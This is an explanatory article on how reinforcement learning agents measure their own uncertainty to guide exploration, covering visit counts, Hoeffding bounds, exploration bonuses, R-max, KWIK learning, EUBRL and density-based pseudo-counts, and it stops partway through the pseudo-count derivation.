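# How reinforcement learning agents assess their own knowledge to guide exploration

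## What does an agent know, and what would it mean for it to assess that knowledge?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect as much reward as possible. Such agents have learned to play backgammon at world-class level, fly model helicopters, and play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Nobody tells the agent the right move, so at every moment it must choose between relying on what it has learned and gathering more experience.

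To make that choice well, an agent needs both a good estimate of what each action is worth and some measure of how far to trust that estimate. Strehl and Littman, in *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call this measure "meta-knowledge" and point out that without it an agent could hardly determine when to explore and when to rely on its model of the world. Here, an agent knows something to the extent that its past experience determines the answer. Assessing that knowledge means computing, from the same experience, how firmly the answer is determined.

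### States, actions and value estimates

An agent's *state* is the situation it is in, and its *actions* are the things it can do there. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. After every action, the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. If the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the problem is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in the field.

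A small example, adapted from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates the basic ideas. An agent moves through a corridor of three cells with an exit at each end, stepping forward or back. Leaving by the far exit, past cell 3, gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives 0, including leaving by the near exit, behind cell 1. An *episode* is one run from the start to an exit.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

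$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, so in the corridor only the forward step from cell 3 has any value. With $\gamma = 1$ delay does not reduce a reward's value, so an agent in cell 2 has no reason to prefer forward to back, since it can reach the far exit eventually either way. With a value in between, such as 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest route.

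The *value estimate*, or Q-value, written $Q(s,a)$, is the agent's learned prediction of the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The correct values for an agent that acts as well as possible satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, stepping forward has a value of 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1.

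The agent starts out without these numbers and has to approach them step by step. *Temporal-difference learning* does this by comparing the estimate before a step with what the step revealed. The version for Q-values, Q-learning, computes an error $\delta$ and moves the estimate by a fraction $\eta$ of it:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta$$

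Suppose the table starts with all zeros and $\eta = 1$. In the first episode, the agent eventually steps forward from cell 3 and collects the reward, so the estimate for that step becomes 1. Every other entry is still 0. In the second episode, it steps from cell 2 to cell 3, where the best estimate is now 1, so the estimate for that step becomes 0.9. In the third, the estimate for stepping forward from cell 1 becomes 0.81. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per episode. Because each estimate depends on the next one along, an error near the far exit also spreads back to the near end.

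The agent does not step back out of cell 1 until the fifth episode, when it leaves by the near exit and gets no reward. The table's entry for that action is 0 before the step, because the programmer filled the table with zeros, and 0 afterwards, because 0 is the correct value. The value estimate alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent has learned that value or is still using the initial one.

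With a table, Q-learning provably converges to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the steps $\eta$ shrink at a suitable rate. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so the usual approach is to compute $Q_w(s,a)$ with a neural network, whose weights $w$ are trained to reduce the squared error $\delta^2$ on transitions the agent has stored. Because the network generalises, adjusting it for one state also shifts its estimates for others, some of which the agent has never visited. It returns an estimate for any input, with no indication of whether that estimate is well-founded or a guess.

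Having plenty of data does not always help either. In a classic seven-state problem that *Reinforcement Learning* reproduces, every reward is 0, so every true value is 0, and a linear formula could represent those values exactly. But when temporal-difference learning uses data from a policy other than the one being evaluated, the weights grow without bound.

### Exploring, exploiting and the trouble with random actions

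An agent *exploits* when it takes the action with the highest value estimate, and it *explores* when it takes another action to learn. An agent that only exploits easily gets stuck. RiverSwim, one of the test problems in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), is a row of six cells in a river. Swimming downstream always succeeds, and the cell at the downstream end gives a small immediate reward, which adds up to 1,000 over an episode of 200 steps. The large reward is upstream, where each attempt to swim forward succeeds only 35 percent of the time, and there are no rewards on the way. An agent that only exploits will stay at the downstream end permanently if it has found the small reward and its value estimates for everything else are zero.

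The simplest fix is to add some randomness. An *epsilon-greedy* agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. *Boltzmann exploration* picks each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\tau)$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is. With two actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the epsilon-greedy agent picks the action with the lower estimate 5 percent of the time, whether the estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. Boltzmann exploration with $\tau = 1$ is more sensible, because it almost never picks that action in the first case and picks it 45 percent of the time in the second.

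Both rules use only the estimates, though, and the textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* points out that they therefore treat an action the agent has tried many times the same as one it has hardly tried. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls such methods *dithering* and adds that they never rule out a bad action.

How much this costs becomes plain in a longer corridor. Suppose that the end is 20 steps away, that each cell offers two actions, and that the wrong one ends the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a chain of this kind. Only the end pays a reward, so until the agent first gets there it has no reward information, all its estimates stay equal, and a dithering agent is simply tossing a coin in each cell. It reaches the end with probability

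$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

On average, then, it needs about a million episodes to see the reward once, and every extra step doubles the number.

The figure depends on the penalty for a wrong step. If a wrong step moved the agent back only one cell, a random walk would reach the end after about 400 steps. The figure also depends on the agent choosing a new random action in every cell. A modified rule that repeats a random action several times in a row does well when the same action leads forward in every cell. Deep Sea, a standard test on an $N$ by $N$ grid, prevents this rule from working so well by randomly fixing which of the two actions moves right in each cell. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) scores agents on Deep Sea by the share of runs in which they learn faster than the $2^N$ episodes that dithering would take.

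An agent that kept a record of what it had tried would need at most 21 episodes in the 20-step corridor, because each failure rules out one action in one cell and there are only 20 cells. In each episode, the agent has to walk back through the cells it has mastered and then try something new in the first cell it hasn't. Researchers call this *deep exploration*, which means following a plan over many steps to reach something informative, rather than varying single actions at random. One way to achieve this is *optimism*, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. The optimistic agent in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* solves a comparable problem of depth $N$ within $N$ episodes.

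### Uncertainty that experience can remove, and uncertainty that it cannot

The agent can rule out an action after one failure only because nothing in that corridor happens by chance. In Lazy Chain, a test problem in *EUBRL* (2025), every move has a fixed probability of having the opposite of its intended effect. A single bad outcome there is weak evidence against an action, and the agent has to separate two kinds of uncertainty.

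*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the world and remains however much experience an agent gathers. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from too little or unsuitable experience, so more experience can remove it. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. Applying the same force to the car twice will not produce exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can determine precisely. This uncertainty is aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, their uncertainty about the mass is epistemic, and a better weighing will narrow the range. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because aleatoric uncertainty is what nobody can realistically eliminate, and Badings and colleagues concede that the meaning of "realistically" may be a matter of philosophical debate.

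Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often occur together. In RiverSwim, an upstream stroke succeeds with probability 0.35. The randomness of each stroke is aleatoric, and the agent's ignorance of the probability is epistemic. After ten strokes, four of them successful, any probability from about 0.2 to 0.7 is still plausible. After ten thousand strokes, the agent will know the probability to within about 0.01, but the outcome of each stroke will be just as random.

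The agent's current knowledge can therefore take the form of a range of probabilities. Suppose an action succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and fails with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The two must add up to 1, so the chance of success is at least 0.6. A cautious planner would assume 0.6, and an optimistic explorer would assume 0.8. If the agent also has reason to think some values in the range are more likely than others, it can keep a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the possible values given its experience.

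### Certainty and appropriateness

Epistemic uncertainty raises two questions, and a good answer to one can hide a bad answer to the other. *Certainty* is how precisely the agent's experience determines an estimate. *Appropriateness* is whether that experience is relevant to the situation where the agent uses the estimate. For example, thousands of braking tests on dry asphalt give a precise estimate of a car's stopping distance, but that estimate does not apply on an icy road.

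*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example small enough to work by hand. An agent travels repeatedly from a start to a goal and wants the lowest-cost of three paths. Each stretch of path, or edge, is labeled with three numbers, each 0 or 1. An edge's cost is the sum of its three numbers, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights are $w = [1, 2, 0]$. The agent knows the map and all the labels but not the weights, and it observes each edge's cost on crossing it.

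All three paths share four edges labelled $[1,1,1]$, which cost $1 + 2 + 0 = 3$ each, or 12 together. The top path adds two edges labelled $[0,0,1]$, at no cost, for a total of 12. The middle path adds one edge labelled $[1,0,0]$, for 13. The bottom path adds $[0,1,1]$, which costs 2, and $[0,0,0]$, which costs nothing, for 14. (The paper prints 15 for the bottom path in one place and 14 in another; 14 is what the labels give.)

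Knowing nothing yet, the agent takes the path with the fewest edges, the middle one. It observes a cost of 3 four times and a cost of 1 once. Ordinary regression then fits weights to these observations, and $[1,1,1]$ is a natural choice because it matches all five exactly. These weights predict a cost of 14 for the top path, 13 for the middle and 14 for the bottom, so the agent takes the middle path again and observes the same costs. Its predictions for that path are always exact, so it never changes its weights and keeps taking the path forever, even though another path costs 12.

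The trouble is that many other weights fit just as well. The observations require the first weight to be 1 and the other two to add up to 2, and they settle nothing further. A more careful learner asks which costs follow from the data whatever the weights may be, and linear algebra gives the answer:

- The middle path costs 13, because the agent has observed every edge on it.
- The bottom path costs 14. An edge labelled $[0,0,0]$ costs nothing under any weights, and $[0,1,1]$ equals $[1,1,1] - [1,0,0]$, so its cost must be $3 - 1 = 2$.
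- The cost of the top path is open. No combination of the observed labels produces $[0,0,1]$, so the observations place no limit on what such an edge costs.

| Path | True cost | Regression after one walk | What follows from that walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 12 | 14 | undetermined |
| Middle | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Regression assigns 14 to both the top and bottom paths. The data determine this value for the bottom path, but it is a guess for the top path. Similarly, a 0 in the corridor's table could be a value the agent learned or a placeholder.

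The careful learner is again optimistic and provisionally sets the unknown edge cost to zero. That makes the top path look like 12, so the agent tries it on the second trip. It observes that $[0,0,1]$ costs 0, which means the third weight is 0 and hence the second is 2. It can now compute the cost of every path, and it stays on the top one. If the unknown edges had cost 5 each, the top path would have cost 22, and the agent would have gone back to the middle path after one trip, this time knowing that the top path was worse. Li and colleagues note that, in general, each trip either follows a cheapest path or reveals the cost of a label independent of the earlier ones, so with three weights the agent can take a suboptimal path at most three times.

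This learner has an easy time of it, because costs come without noise and one crossing settles an edge. With noisy observations it has to average, and then certainty and appropriateness both become matters of degree. Strehl and Littman measure each with a number. They collect the past inputs $x_1, \dots, x_m$ as the rows of a matrix $X$ and use the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ to sort directions into those that the data cover well (eigenvalue at least 1) and those that they barely cover. For a new input $x$, a vector $\bar q$ holds the coefficients with which past inputs combine to reproduce the well-covered part of $x$. A second vector, $\bar v$, holds whatever part of $x$ lies in the barely covered directions. The learner makes a prediction only if both vectors are short. Otherwise it declines to predict and observes the answer instead, the defining move of what Strehl and Littman named "know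 what it knows" learning. The reason that both lengths matter is a bound on the error of a prediction made with estimated weights $\hat\theta$ in place of the true $\theta$:

$$|(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top x| \le \lVert\bar q\rVert\, \Delta_E(\hat\theta) + 2\lVert\bar v\rVert$$

Here $\Delta_E(\hat\theta)$ measures how far the predictions of $\hat\theta$ stray from the true ones on the past inputs.

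If an agent has observed the same input, of length 1, $m$ times, each coefficient for that input is $1/m$ and $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which falls from 1 after one observation to 0.1 after a hundred. For a new input at right angles to everything in the data, $\bar q$ is exactly zero, so a learner that checked only $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ would completely trust its prediction. It can avoid this mistake by also checking $\lVert\bar v\rVert$, which is 1 for the new input.

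The unexplored edge on the top path falls between these extremes. Part of $[0,0,1]$ lies in directions that the middle path covers, and repeated walks shrink that part's $\bar q$ towards zero. The rest lies in a direction that the middle path never touches, so $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ for the unexplored edge cannot fall below 0.71, however often the agent walks the middle path. Strehl and Littman's limit for $\lVert\bar v\rVert$ is a quarter of the error they tolerate and never exceeds 0.25.

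## What can an agent be certain of by counting its visits?

When an environment has few enough states to list, an agent can learn about each action in each state separately. Its certainty about taking action $a$ in state $s$ then depends on the *visit count* $n(s,a)$, the number of times it has taken $a$ in $s$.

*Learning and Using Models* (Hester and Stone, 2011) describes an agent that takes 50 steps in a world with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, and tallies where each action led. From state 1 it took action 0 ten times and landed in state 0 six times, so it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.6. From state 0 it took action 1 fourteen times and stayed in state 0 thirteen times, which gives 0.93. The 0.6 is exactly right and the other estimates are only roughly right, even though the 0.6 is based on the fewest visits. The agent cannot discover this from its tallies,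 but it can use them to limit how wrong each estimate could plausibly be.

### From a count to a confidence statement

The usual tool is *Hoeffding's inequality*. Suppose an agent averages $T$ independent outcomes, each between 0 and 1, to get an estimate $\hat p$ of the true mean $p$. Then

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2T\varepsilon^2}$$

If the agent accepts a probability $\delta$ of being off by more than $\varepsilon$, it can set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for the number of trials:

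$$T \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Estimating a coin's unknown chance of heads to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence takes 185 tosses. Estimating it to within 0.05 takes 738, because halving the error quadruples the number. Raising the confidence adds far fewer tosses. Going from 95 to 99 percent at an accuracy of 0.1 increases the number only from 185 to 265.

Solving Hoeffding's inequality for the error instead gives the half-width of a confidence interval after $n$ visits, $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. At 95 percent confidence this is 0.43 after 10 visits and 0.014 after 10,000. For ten upstream strokes in RiverSwim, four of them successful, the interval runs from 0 to 0.83. A calculation specific to success-or-failure outcomes gives a narrower range, about 0.2 to 0.7. Hoeffding's interval is wider because the inequality holds for any outcomes between 0 and 1.

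An agent also has to estimate many probabilities accurately at once. RiverSwim has six cells, two actions and six possible next cells, so there are 72 transition probabilities. If the agent divides its allowance $\delta = 0.05$ equally among them, the chance that any of the 72 estimates is off by more than 0.1 stays below 5 percent. The agent then needs 399 visits to each cell-action pair instead of 185, or 4,788 visits across all twelve pairs.

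All of this assumes that each visit is an independent draw from the same probabilities. If the river's current changes, the old strokes still add to the count but no longer reflect the new probabilities, so the interval becomes too narrow.

### Optimism and the exploration bonus

An optimistic agent ranks its actions by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. Suppose it has tried one action 738 times with an average reward of 0.5, and another 10 times with an average of 0.3. The upper ends are 0.55 and 0.73, so the agent takes the second action. If that action keeps averaging 0.3, its upper end drops below 0.55 after its 30th trial, and the agent goes back to the first.

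The amount that the agent adds to the estimate is an *exploration bonus*. Since the interval shrinks with the square root of the count, the bonus takes the form $\beta/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, with $\beta$ setting its size. In a world with many states, the agent adds the bonus to the reward and lets it pass through the Bellman equation, using its estimated rewards $\hat r$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$:

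$$\tilde Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}} + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \tilde Q(s',a')$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a bonus of 1 on an action two steps ahead adds 0.81 to the value of heading towards it. The agent therefore plans a route to the places it knows least, which is called deep exploration.

This is the bonus form of *model-based interval estimation*. The full version computes an interval for each reward and each set of transition probabilities, then uses them to derive upper limits on the action values. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2018) gives the bonus with $n$ in place of $\sqrt n$, but Hoeffding's inequality yields the square root. After 100 visits a plausible error is still 0.14, while $1/n$ is 0.01, so a bonus of that size would be too small to make the agent retry a good action that had a run of bad luck. A $1/n$ bonus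 works only if the programmer multiplies it by a very large factor.

An agent can be optimistic without counting its visits. If the programmer fills the table of value estimates with high numbers, every visit lowers an entry and the agent drifts towards entries that are still high. Szita and Lőrincz point out that numbers set too high take a long time to come down. An agent that plans with a learned model has the opposite problem, because planning to convergence erases the initial values. Szita and Lőrincz therefore build the optimism into the model. It starts with one imaginary visit to each state-action pair, and each of these visits leads to a "Garden of Eden" state with an enormous reward. After $n$ real visits to a pair, the model still gives that state a probability of $1/(n+1)$.

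### R-max

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, reduces certainty to a yes-or-no label. A state-action pair is *unknown* until the agent has visited it $m$ times, and *known* from then on. For known pairs, the agent's model uses the estimated rewards and probabilities. In the model, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the agent receives the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ forever, so the pair is worth $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if the maximum reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent computes the best policy for this model and follows it.

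If the policy keeps to known pairs, the model is accurate along the whole route, and since the model overestimates the value of all other pairs, the policy must be close to the best one in the real world. Otherwise the policy leads the agent to an unknown pair, and reaching it raises that pair's count. Each pair's count can rise at most $m$ times while the pair is unknown, so the agent can't explore indefinitely.

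That argument yields a bound on *sample complexity*, the number of steps on which the agent's policy is worse than the best one by more than $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample complexity of R-max is at most polynomial in the number of states and actions, $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Interval estimation, its bonus form and the Garden of Eden method also have polynomial bounds.

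These bounds describe how difficulty grows, but they are useless for predicting how long an agent will take to learn. With rewards scaled to at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a tolerated loss of 0.6 (where the largest possible value is 10), the Garden of Eden proof requires about 440 million visits ($m$) for a world as small as RiverSwim. Yet Szita and Lőrincz's agents did well within 5,000 steps.

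They compared the methods on a version of RiverSwim and on SixArms, which has a central state with six slot machines whose chances of winning run from 1 down to 0.01. A win takes the agent to a state where it can collect between 50 and 6,000 per step, depending on the machine. The table gives the total reward in millions, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Method | RiverSwim | SixArms |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | 3.01 | 2.82 |
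| Interval estimation | 3.17 | 9.21 |
| Interval estimation, bonus form | 3.09 | 9.49 |
| Garden of Eden model | 3.20 | 10.01 |

The methods perform about equally well in RiverSwim, but in SixArms R-max collects less than a third of the reward the others do. A likely reason is that R-max labels a machine as either known or unknown, so it treats one with $m-1$ pulls exactly like one with none, whereas the other methods update after every pull. Every method's parameters were tuned to these problems, so the gap does not come from a careless setting of $m$.

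### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

R-max only needs its counts to give either an accurate prediction or "unknown", with a limit on how often "unknown" can come up. Li and colleagues generalized this requirement into a framework called "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning.

The learner starts with a class of hypotheses and the tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The environment picks the true hypothesis from this class, then presents inputs one at a time, possibly chosen adversarially. For each input, the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is not within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, and the probability of failure must not exceed $\delta$. The learner sees the output, possibly with noise, only when it abstains. The number of abstentions over the entire run must stay under a fixed bound, ideally a polynomial one.

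Two older models of learning differ from KWIK in the errors they allow. In *probably approximately correct* learning, inputs come from a fixed distribution, so a learner need only do well on the kind of input it trained on. An exploring agent can't rely on that, because what it learns changes where it goes. In the *mistake-bound* model, inputs can come in any order, but the learner may make only a limited number of errors and finds out about each one. An agent that wrongly rules out a path never takes it, so it never discovers the error, as in the path-cost example.

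The simplest KWIK learner, *memorisation*, abstains on every input it hasn't seen, stores the answer, and repeats it afterwards. Without noise, it abstains at most once per input. *Enumeration* keeps a list of all hypotheses that still fit the data and predicts only when they all give the same output. Each abstention eliminates at least one hypothesis, so with $|H|$ hypotheses it abstains at most $|H| - 1$ times.

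Li and colleagues illustrate the gap with a bar that has $n$ regulars. One of them, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he comes, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The learner must predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible guest lists, and memorisation may abstain on all of them. There are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so enumeration abstains at most 89 times. Suppose three regulars come on the first night and a fight breaks out. The instigator must be one of the three and the peacemaker one of the other seven, which leaves 21 possible assignments. The learner can now predict a quiet night for any group made up only of those seven, although it has never seen such a group.

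The basic noisy case is learning a coin's probability of heads. The learner answers "I don't know" 185 times and from then on predicts the probability to within 0.1. Running one coin learner for every combination of state, action and next state gives the transition estimates that R-max uses. "Unknown" in R-max means that a coin learner still answers "I don't know", and any other KWIK learner can replace the coin learners.

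### Regression with two tests

This matters when states are continuous, so that the agent never visits the same one twice and every count is zero or one. Strehl and Littman's regression learner, which predicts only when both $\bar q$ and $\bar v$ are short, can then take the place of the coins. For each new input $x$ with $d$ coordinates, it works as follows:

1. It computes $\bar q = X\bar U\bar\Lambda^{-1}\bar U^\top x$, where the rows of $X$ are the stored inputs, $\bar U$ holds the well-covered directions and $\bar\Lambda$ their eigenvalues, and it collects the components of $x$ along the barely covered directions in $\bar v$.
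2. If $\lVert\bar q\rVert \le \alpha_1$ and $\lVert\bar v\rVert \le \alpha_2$, it finds the weights of length at most 1 that best fit the stored data and predicts with them.
3. If either length is over its limit, it answers "I don't know", observes the output, and stores the new input and output.

Li and colleagues describe the length of $\bar q$ as a measure of the "number and proximity" of earlier samples, and the length of $\bar v$ as a measure of their appropriateness. A table is a special case of this scheme in which every state-action pair has its own coordinate, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for the rest. The visit counts are then the diagonal entries of $X^\top X$, and $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ for a pair with $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt n$, as for any input observed $n$ times. The square root in the exploration bonus is therefore a length that an agent can compute even without visit counts.

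A prediction that passes both tests is almost certainly within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. Since $\alpha_2$ is $\varepsilon/4$, Strehl and Littman's error bound limits the error from barely covered directions to $\varepsilon/2$. For the total error to exceed $\varepsilon$, more than $\varepsilon/2$ would have to come from the well-covered directions, where $\lVert\bar q\rVert$ is tiny. That is possible only if the fitted weights are badly wrong on the stored inputs. Weights that wrong would almost certainly fit the stored outputs worse than the true weights do, and the learner chose the weights that fit best.

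For the two tests, the limit $\alpha_1$ has to be of the order of $\varepsilon^2/d$, and the bound on the number of abstentions grows like $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerated error multiplies this bound by 16, compared with 4 when estimating a coin's bias. Without noise, $d$ abstentions would be enough.

The agent explores by running one copy of this learner for each coordinate of the next state. If any copy abstains on a state and action, the agent treats that pair as unknown and gives it the highest possible value, as in R-max. Strehl and Littman proved that the number of steps on which the agent follows a policy whose value is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal is again polynomial. The designer must supply the reward function, the noise level and the features in which the world is linear.

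### What the guarantees leave out

Some simple classes can't be KWIK-learned efficiently. Suppose a learner knows that a door opens only when certain of 20 switches are on, but doesn't know that all 20 are needed. The environment presents combinations of switches from smallest to largest, and the door stays shut until all 20 are on. At each new combination, nothing the learner has seen rules out that the switches now on are exactly the ones needed, so it has to abstain more than a million times. A mistake-bound learner can guess "shut" whenever it is unsure and will be wrong at most 21 times. Li and colleagues show that for conjunctions of $n$ Boolean variables, the number of abstentions can be of the order of $2^{n/2}$ or more. Presenting the smallest combinations first, as in the door example, raises it to nearly $2^n$.

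The learner abstains a million times because the environment sets the switches, and does so unhelpfully. A learner that could set them itself would find the answer in 20 tests, by turning them all on and then switching off one at a time. An agent that has to cross its world to reach each test is somewhere between these two cases. According to *reliable prediction*, a post on the Alignment Forum, KWIK-learnability is hard to prove beyond linear predictors and short lists of candidate hypotheses. Neural networks are well outside these two classes.

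The other gap is the assumption that the hypothesis class contains the true function. Suppose the true output is $x^2$ and the learner fits a straight line to a hundred observations at $x = 0$ and a hundred at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.5$ the line predicts 0.5, but the true value is 0.25. Both tests still pass. The learner's measure of uncertainty, $\lVert\bar q\rVert$, is 0.07 at the midpoint and 0.1 at either end, so the learner is more certain in the middle, where it has no data, than at the ends. More observations at the two ends would raise its certainty further and leave the error at 0.25.

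Li and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2008. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) addressed it by relaxing the definition so that even the best available hypothesis may be somewhat wrong. An efficient learner in this looser sense still gives an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but learning can become substantially slower, even on simple problems. The bar example suggests why. If a fight can occasionally break out for some other reason, one surprising night no longer rules out a casting, so an abstention no longer always removes a hypothesis.

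### Discounting rewards that the agent hardly knows

The optimistic methods above add a bonus to a reward estimate without changing the estimate. In *EUBRL* (December 2025), Ma and Lee argue that an estimate from one or two visits may be badly wrong, and that planning spreads the error to the values of other states. Their method, also called EUBRL, adds a bonus and also gives the estimate less weight.

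It is a Bayesian method for worlds with finitely many states and actions. The agent keeps a posterior over the transition probabilities and rewards, and plans with the posterior's average model. It also computes the epistemic uncertainty $\mathcal{E}(s,a)$ of each pair, a measure of how much the models in the posterior disagree. Dividing by the largest possible value gives a weight between 0 and 1, $P_U = \mathcal{E}/\mathcal{E}_{\max}$. The agent then plans with this reward in place of the average estimate $\bar r$:

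$$r^{\text{EUBRL}}(s,a) = (1 - P_U)\,\bar r(s,a) + P_U\,\mathcal{E}(s,a)$$

In the first part of their analysis, Ma and Lee use $\mathcal{E} = 1/\sqrt n$, which has a maximum of 1. After one visit, $P_U$ is 1 and the agent ignores the reward estimate. After four visits, the estimate has half the weight, so an error of 0.4 in it enters the plan as 0.2, whereas with an additive bonus the full 0.4 would enter. After a hundred visits, the estimate has 90 percent of the weight.

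If the uncertainty term is smaller than the reward estimate it replaces, a little-known action can look worse than it should, and the agent will avoid it. Ma and Lee therefore multiply the uncertainty by a scaling factor, which must be large for their guarantee to hold. They also prove that the method can fail permanently with a factor of 1. In their counterexample, the agent chooses between two actions with a prior that is confidently wrong. It starts with little uncertainty, settles on the worse action, and with high probability keeps choosing it. A related problem occurs with a common prior that estimates uncertainty from the spread of observed rewards, because the uncertainty can fall to zero too early when rewards hardly vary.

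With a suitable factor and prior, the bound on EUBRL's sample complexity is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\left(\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{S^2A}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\log\frac1\delta\right)$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. When $\varepsilon$ is small the first term dominates, and it matches, up to logarithmic factors, the least that any algorithm can achieve. Ma and Lee describe this as the first such result for an agent that learns by acting in an endless, discounted problem. They prove a similar bound on *regret*, the total shortfall over $T$ steps, which is near-optimal once $T$ reaches $S^3A/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 4,320 steps for a world the size of RiverSwim and about 300 billion for a grid of 50 by 50 cells.

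EUBRL's advantage was smaller on easy problems than on hard ones. On Chain, a noisy problem with five states, EUBRL averaged a total reward of 3,473 over 1,000 steps, against 3,462 for the interval-estimation bonus and 3,090 for R-max. The standard error of EUBRL's average was 16, so its lead over the bonus may be due to chance. On the noisy version of Deep Sea, EUBRL with an exploratory setting succeeded in every run at every size tested.

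In Lazy Chain, Ma and Lee also tried a prior that all states share, so that a move in one cell teaches the agent about moves in all the others. With this prior, the agent needed fewer steps and succeeded more often, because moves have much the same effect all along the chain.

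## How can an agent count experience when situations never repeat exactly?

The guarantees for counting agents require the agent to return to the same states many times, which hardly ever happens in a video game or on a real robot. A sensor that reports a car's speed to six decimal places will almost never give the same reading twice, and a game's screen changes whenever anything on it moves. Nearly every state is therefore new, and an exploration bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ is as large in a state that resembles a thousand earlier ones as in a state unlike any of them.

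An agent can let a visit to one state also count towards similar states. This gives a *pseudo-count*, an estimated visit count for a state that the agent may never have seen exactly. Methods differ mainly in how they decide which states are similar.

### Dividing the world into regions

The simplest method lays a fixed grid over the state space and counts visits to each cell. This works when the state has only a few coordinates. In *MountainCar*, a test problem in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the state consists of a position and a velocity, and 50 bins for each give 2,500 cells. Six continuous coordinates with 50 bins each give 15.6 billion. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) tried such a grid on a simulated lunar lander and found that almost every state fell into a cell of its own, so the counts rarely rose above one. A grid also counts two nearly identical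 states separately if a cell boundary runs between them, and treats states at opposite corners of a cell as the same.

*Hashing* replaces the cell with a short code computed from the state. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers a version in which the agent keeps a table of how often each code has occurred, so codes that never occur take up no memory. The hash function should give nearby states the same code. One way is to take 16 random weighted sums of the state's coordinates and keep only their signs, which gives 65,536 possible codes. Other methods learn clusters of states from data, or draw a ball around each stored state and count the other stored states inside it.

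Each of these choices assumes that certain situations are alike, and the count is only as reliable as that assumption. Suppose one cell covers both dry and icy stretches of road, and a braking manoeuvre succeeds with probability 0.8 on the dry parts and 0.2 on the icy ones. After 10,000 attempts, half on each surface, the agent estimates about 0.5 with a Hoeffding interval of plus or minus 0.014. The interval is narrow, but the estimate is wrong by about 0.3 on either surface because half of the attempts were made on the other one. Cells that are too small make the agent too uncertain, because it treats each slightly different patch of dry road as unexplored.

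### Counts from a density model

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) shows how to estimate a count from a *density model*, which estimates how probable each state is, given the states so far. Seeing a state again raises its estimated probability by a large proportion if the state is rare and hardly at all if it is common, so the size of the rise can be used to estimate the count.

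Let $p$ be the model's probability for a state now, and $p'$ its probability after one more sighting of that state. Bellemare and colleagues postulate a pseudo-count $N$ for the state and a total $n$ for all states, and require both to behave like ordinary counts:

$$p = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad p' = \frac{N+1}{n+1}$$

The first equation gives $N = pn$. Substituting this into the second gives $p'(n+1) = pn + 1$, so $n = (1-p')/(p'-p)$, and therefore

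$$N = \frac{p\,(1-p')}{p'-p}$$

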